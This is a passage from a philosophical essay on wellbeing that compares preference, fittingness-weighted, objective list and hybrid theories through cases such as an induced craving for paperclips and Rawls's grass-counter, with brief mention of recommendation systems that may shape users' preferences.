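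As evidence of harm, Franklin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alfano and colleagues, which they say found that a recommendation system will promote extremist content to keep users engaged. Neither what a system recommends nor what people then watch shows whether they have come to want extremist videos for their own sake or simply watch whatever comes next. More data of the same kind may not help. Franklin and colleagues also mention that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an observer cannot work out both what someone prefers and how rational she is from her behaviour alone, without making normative assumptions.

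In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to induce, intensify or narrow, in which case people's choices would no longer be independent evidence of what is good for them. The paper is a conceptual review and does not measure how often this happens. Within that limit the reasoning is sound, because a company that created a craving for its product could have very satisfied customers even if the product did them no good.

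Ruan instead proposes judging such systems by whether they add to people's lasting ability to flourish, which includes their health, relationships, agency and sense of meaning. A service that induced a harmless, sociable hobby might do well by this standard, and one that fed people's existing bad habits might do badly. The standard therefore depends on a view about what is good for people, and the origin of their preferences matters only as one of the things that affect that good.

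## Whether some things are not worth wanting

Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns money by solving difficult mathematical problems but lives to count blades of grass. His desire is about as odd as the craving for paperclips, but nobody installed it. Many people think he is wasting his life, and they can't be objecting to anything a technician did.

It is not yet fair to compare him with the paperclip-wanter, because she gave up her work and most of her friends, while he may have given up nothing. Suppose he also had friends, drifted away from them as counting took up more of his time, and doesn't miss them. The two now seem to be doing about equally well. If we learned that a technician had given him his love of grass when he was twenty, we would object to what the technician did, but few of us would change our minds about how much good an afternoon of counting does him.

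People are probably still judging the desire partly by its origin. A preference theorist might suspect this because Harsanyi thought that pointless behaviour suggests a disturbed mind. But people also look down on pointless activities with innocent origins. Heathwood, who defends the grass-counter, grants that throwing a ball against a wall is quaint for an afternoon and pathetic for a lifetime. Yet it is easy to understand how someone comes to throw a ball against a wall.

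Critics of preference theories often treat it as obvious that counting grass does the man no good. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, points out that Rawls introduced him to make the opposite point. Rawls suggested that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex, which is why they tend to prefer chess to draughts. The grass-counter is an exception, but Rawls thought a person's good depends on the plan of life he would rationally choose, whether or not he fits the generalisation. Rawls therefore concluded that "the good for this man is indeed counting blades of grass."

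### Weighting desires by what they are for

Someone who rejects Rawls's conclusion but still thinks that desires matter might look for a fault in how a person's desires fit together. On this view, a change in her desires is rational if it makes them more coherent. *The Desire Machine* argues that coherence is the wrong test. A person with no desires is perfectly coherent, yet it would be better for her to want something. An adult's desires are too different from those she had at five to be a more coherent version of them, but growing up was not irrational. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. The cellist who has taken the paperclip pill also passes the coherence test.

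Forrester proposes instead that a desire can fit or fail to fit its object, as other attitudes can. Fear of a dog is fitting if the dog could hurt you, and admiration is fitting if its object is admirable. If wanting something means seeing it as good, a desire is fitting when its object really is desirable. On this view, satisfying a desire adds more to a person's wellbeing the more fitting the desire is.

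We can write this as a weighted sum. Let *s* be the strength of each satisfied desire and *f* its fittingness, from 0 to 1. The person's wellbeing is

*W* = *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*s*ₙ.

If the cellist's pill gives her a craving for paperclips of strength 10, and its fittingness is 0.05, her satisfied craving adds 0.5 to her wellbeing instead of 10. (Forrester gives no figures, so all the weights here are invented.) Before the pill, her total on the simple theory was 4, but we can't compare 0.5 with 4, because her original desires need weights too. Suppose that her desires to play the cello well and to be reconciled with her brother each have a fittingness of 0.9, and her desire to live by the sea has 0.6. Forrester mentions only satisfied desires, but if we subtract frustrated ones with the same kind of weight, her total without the pill is

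(0.9 × 5) − (0.9 × 4) + (0.6 × 3) = 2.7.

The pill therefore takes her from 2.7 to 0.5. With these weights for her old desires, it would benefit her only if the fittingness of wanting paperclips were above 0.27. If the fittingness stays at 0.05, the craving would have to be stronger than 54. That is far stronger than her love of the cello, but the theory sets no limit on how strong a craving can be, so the technician could still benefit her by making the craving strong enough.

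The ranking can also reverse with ordinary strengths. Suppose the weights for the cello and the sea fall to 0.5 and 0.4, but the weight for her brother stays at 0.9. Her total without the pill is now 2.5 − 3.6 + 1.2 = 0.1, so the pill makes her better off. Wanting her brother back is so fitting that his silence counts heavily against her life, and she does better by caring only about paperclips. Counting only satisfied desires would avoid this result, since her total without the pill would be 3.7. But it would also imply that her unanswered longing for her brother does not harm her.

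Forrester allows fittingness to vary between individuals. It is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him. This is sensible, but the technician could then say that he has turned the woman into someone for whom wanting paperclips is fitting, as wanting dog food is for a dog. To answer him, Forrester needs to say which facts about an individual affect what is fitting for it. Her desire for paperclips can't be one of them, or every desire would make itself fitting.

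### Worth having, wanted, or both

A full objective list theory gives desires a smaller role. Arneson, who argued that preference theorists must accept the pill, thinks that wanting something is at most an indicator of its value. On this kind of theory, the cellist's love of music may be a good sign that music is worth having, but craving paperclips doesn't make them any better for her.

Hybrid theories, as *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes them, require both that a thing be objectively valuable and that the person have a favourable attitude towards it. The first requirement excludes desires for worthless things, and the second makes it less likely that a person's supposed good will mean nothing to her. Parfit suggested a theory of this kind, on which taking pleasure in knowledge is valuable, but pleasure in worthless things and knowledge without any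 pleasure are not. On this view, the combination has more value than the sum of its parts taken separately.

This strict version has trouble with matters of taste. If a child prefers vanilla ice cream to strawberry, vanilla is better for her, though neither flavour is more worthy of being liked. Similarly, if two people's lives contain the same friendships, work and learning, equally enjoyed, but one of them also enjoys popping bubble wrap, it is hard to deny that this person's life goes slightly better. A more permissive hybrid theory therefore allows that satisfying an informed desire can benefit someone even when its object has no value, as long as the object isn't bad. It also allows that some valuable things can benefit people who do not want them.

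These theories differ on whether paperclips benefit the driven woman and the delighted woman. The table assumes a craving of strength 10 and uses Heathwood's distinction between pursuing a thing and being attracted to it.

| Theory | The driven woman | The delighted woman |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5 at most, and nothing if only attraction counts | 0.5 |
| Objective list without pleasure | No benefit | No benefit |
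| Objective list with pleasure | No benefit | Her pleasure benefits her |
| Strict hybrid | No benefit | No benefit, because paperclips are not worth having |
| Permissive hybrid | No benefit, because they do not appeal to her | Some benefit |

The permissive theory comes closest to what most people would probably say about an evening the delighted woman spends with her paperclips. It can still imply that the operation was bad for her, because paperclips take up time she could have spent on something better. But if the technician left her work and friendships alone and gave her the paperclips as an extra pleasure, the theory does not imply that she is worse off.

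### Goods that leave a person cold

Railton's worry that nothing can be good for a person if it has no appeal for her particularly challenges objective list theories. Suppose the delighted woman's old friends still visit her every Sunday, but she no longer cares for them and waits for them to go so she can get back to her paperclips. An objective list theorist who thinks friendship is good for everyone seems to have to say that these Sundays are the best part of her week.

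He can reply that friendship involves enjoying each other's company, so what she has on Sundays is no longer friendship. That is convincing for friendship, but less so for other things on his list. A girl whose parents make her practise the violin may develop a fine ear and considerable skill without ever enjoying it. Many people will think that the violin was better for her than something equally tedious that developed nothing, which suggests that Railton's worry does not apply to every good.

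The objective list theorist could also put the love of worthwhile things on his list, and weight it so heavily that nobody could do very well without it. A woman who was indifferent to everything worth having would then be badly off, whatever else she had. Loving paperclips would still be worth nothing on his theory, so he would not be conceding that her wants create value.

A strict hybrid theorist has no difficulty with the Sundays, since he requires that the woman want her friends' company. But he then has to accept that the technician made their company worthless to her by removing her affection for them, even though installing a craving for paperclips could not make paperclips good for her. On this theory, the operation was a disaster for her, yet once it is over, her friends' visits can do her no good unless they might revive her affection.

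Railton's own condition is weaker, because her friends can still be good for her if they would appeal to her on informed reflection. But after a pill as thorough as the cellist's, no reflection would bring the affection back. So anyone who thinks the cellist's brother is still good for the cellist must reject Railton's condition too.

### When both objects are equally worthwhile

Weighting does not help with Dorsey's case of Faith, the pilot who wants to be an astronaut, because he stipulated that the two careers are equally worthwhile. If both careers have a fittingness of 0.8 and both desires have a strength of 5, passing the tests and taking the pill each give her 4, so the weighted sum, like the simple theory, gives her no reason to prefer either. Hybrid theories don't help either, because after taking the pill she will have something that she wants and that is worth having.

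The simple theory gave the cellist's reconciliation with her brother the same score as the pill that made her glad of their estrangement, but weighting scores the reconciliation higher. With the first set of weights, reconciliation gives her 4.5 + 3.6 + 1.8 = 9.9. If being glad of the estrangement has a fittingness of only 0.1, the pill gives her 4.5 + 0.4 + 1.8 = 6.7. But suppose a different pill replaced her love for her brother with an equally strong love for a neighbour who is just as lovable and lives next door. Weighting would no longer score the reconciliation higher, yet many people will still think she should want her brother back.

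Forrester could say that a shared childhood makes it more fitting for her to love her brother than to love the neighbour. This seems right, and it would explain why people are not replaceable the way holidays are. This explanation is harder to extend to Faith, because she has trained for both careers and is already good at one of them. If he says that being an astronaut is more fitting for her because she has wanted it for so long, he is giving her earlier desires authority over her later ones and no longer appealing to the worth of the two careers.

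An objectivist might reasonably accept that he needs two explanations. The low worth of paperclips explains why the paperclip pill is so much worse than one that installs a love of mathematics. Something else, such as the hidden desires that Yu describes, explains why Faith should not take her pill. The need for two explanations would be a stronger objection to his theory if people found Faith's pill as bad as the paperclip pill, but most of us would much sooner lose an ambition to go into space than come to care only about paperclips.

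### What could make something worth wanting

Subjectivists, who think that nothing is good for a person except through her attitudes, ask what makes paperclips or grass not worth wanting. Heathwood considers several things that calling an activity "pointless" might mean. Counting grass may be a poor means to anything else, but that is irrelevant if someone wants to do it for its own sake. Unlike cruelty, it is morally neutral, but so are playing the piano and collecting stamps. Objectivists also can't say that the point of playing the piano is that it is fun, because counting grass can be fun too.

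The remaining possibility is that counting grass lacks excellence. Heathwood has some sympathy with this, but he keeps excellence separate from wellbeing, as he does dignity and achievement. He points out that stopping the man from counting would very likely harm him, even if counting has little excellence. To illustrate the distinction, he imagines twins in a dentist's waiting room, one relishing the piped music and the other listening to a Mozart piano concerto on headphones. They want and enjoy their music equally. Heathwood sees no reason to say that the first twin is worse off for that hour, although the twin's taste may be worse.

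The example is persuasive, partly because an hour in a waiting room is so short. An objectivist could ask which twin you would want your own child to be if the difference lasted a lifetime. Most parents would choose Mozart, and would say they chose it for the child's sake. Heathwood can answer that parents want their children to achieve things and be admirable as well as to be well off, so their choice doesn't isolate wellbeing. He may be right about many parents, but this answer is less plausible for paperclips, because a father who hopes his daughter will love people rather than paperclips doesn't seem to be mainly concerned with how admirable she will be.

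The objectivist can also refuse to give a further source of worth. He is more confident that friendship is worth having than he could be of any theory about why, and the subjectivist has no deeper explanation of why getting what one wants is good either. The subjectivist does start more simply, with one principle that covers everything anybody might want. The objectivist needs a judgement about each kind of thing, and to use the weighted sum he also needs a number. No one has offered a way to find out whether the fittingness of wanting paperclips is 0.05 or 0.3, and with the first set of weights for the cellist's other desires, that choice decides whether the pill is good for her.

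### Harmless eccentrics

Giving outsiders this authority over what is worthwhile is risky for people with unusual tastes. Suppose the grass-counter's desire to count has strength 10 and fittingness 0.05, while his neighbour's desire to hear an opera has strength 1 and fittingness 0.9. Weighting strength by fittingness gives the opera 0.9 and the counting 0.5, although the grass-counter's desire is ten times as strong. A town council that relied on these figures would replace the lawn with an opera house, even if only the neighbour wanted to go.

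The objectivist can reply that a theory of wellbeing does not justify interfering with anyone, and that taking away the lawn would not make the man love opera. But the council has to decide whose interests to serve, not how to improve him, and the theory implies that his interests are small.

Bruckner tries to allow that satisfying eccentric desires can be good for a person without saying the same of every desire. He thinks getting what one wants is good for a person if and only if she could, if asked, describe the thing in a way that lets others understand what she sees in it. They need not find it attractive themselves. The grass-counter might say that counting is as soothing as a walk on the beach, or that he loves noticing how the blades differ. A man who wants to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt might compare it to bowling.

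Ordinary desires have to pass the same test. If a woman wants to watch the sunset but can say only that her parents brought her up to do it, Bruckner doubts that watching it is good for her. Explaining where a desire came from is not enough, so describing her operation would neither help the paperclip-wanter nor count against her. The driven woman fails the test because she can't think why she collects paperclips, while the delighted woman easily passes by explaining how much she enjoys running her fingers through them.

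Bruckner's critics include the philosopher Eden Lin, who thinks that being attracted to a thing should be enough, and that being able to describe its appeal adds nothing. Lin's view seems to fit babies better, since they can't describe what they like about milk. A referee for Bruckner's paper raised the opposite objection, that counting grass is worthless even if we can understand why someone enjoys it. Bruckner answers that an activity with beauty or delight in it is not pointless, and that simply assuming it to be worthless begs the question, as a hedonist would if he dismissed virtue because it isn't pleasant.

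But we can understand these eccentrics because they mention calm, beauty, challenge and delight, which many objective list theorists already count as good. An objectivist can therefore agree that counting grass benefits this man, and say that he has found an unusual way of getting something worth having. The two sides still disagree about someone who is strongly attracted to a thing but can say nothing in its favour. The woman in the original paperclip case may be such a person. The technician made paperclips seem wonderful to her without changing how they look or feel, and if we asked what was wonderful about them, she might be able to say only that they were paperclips.
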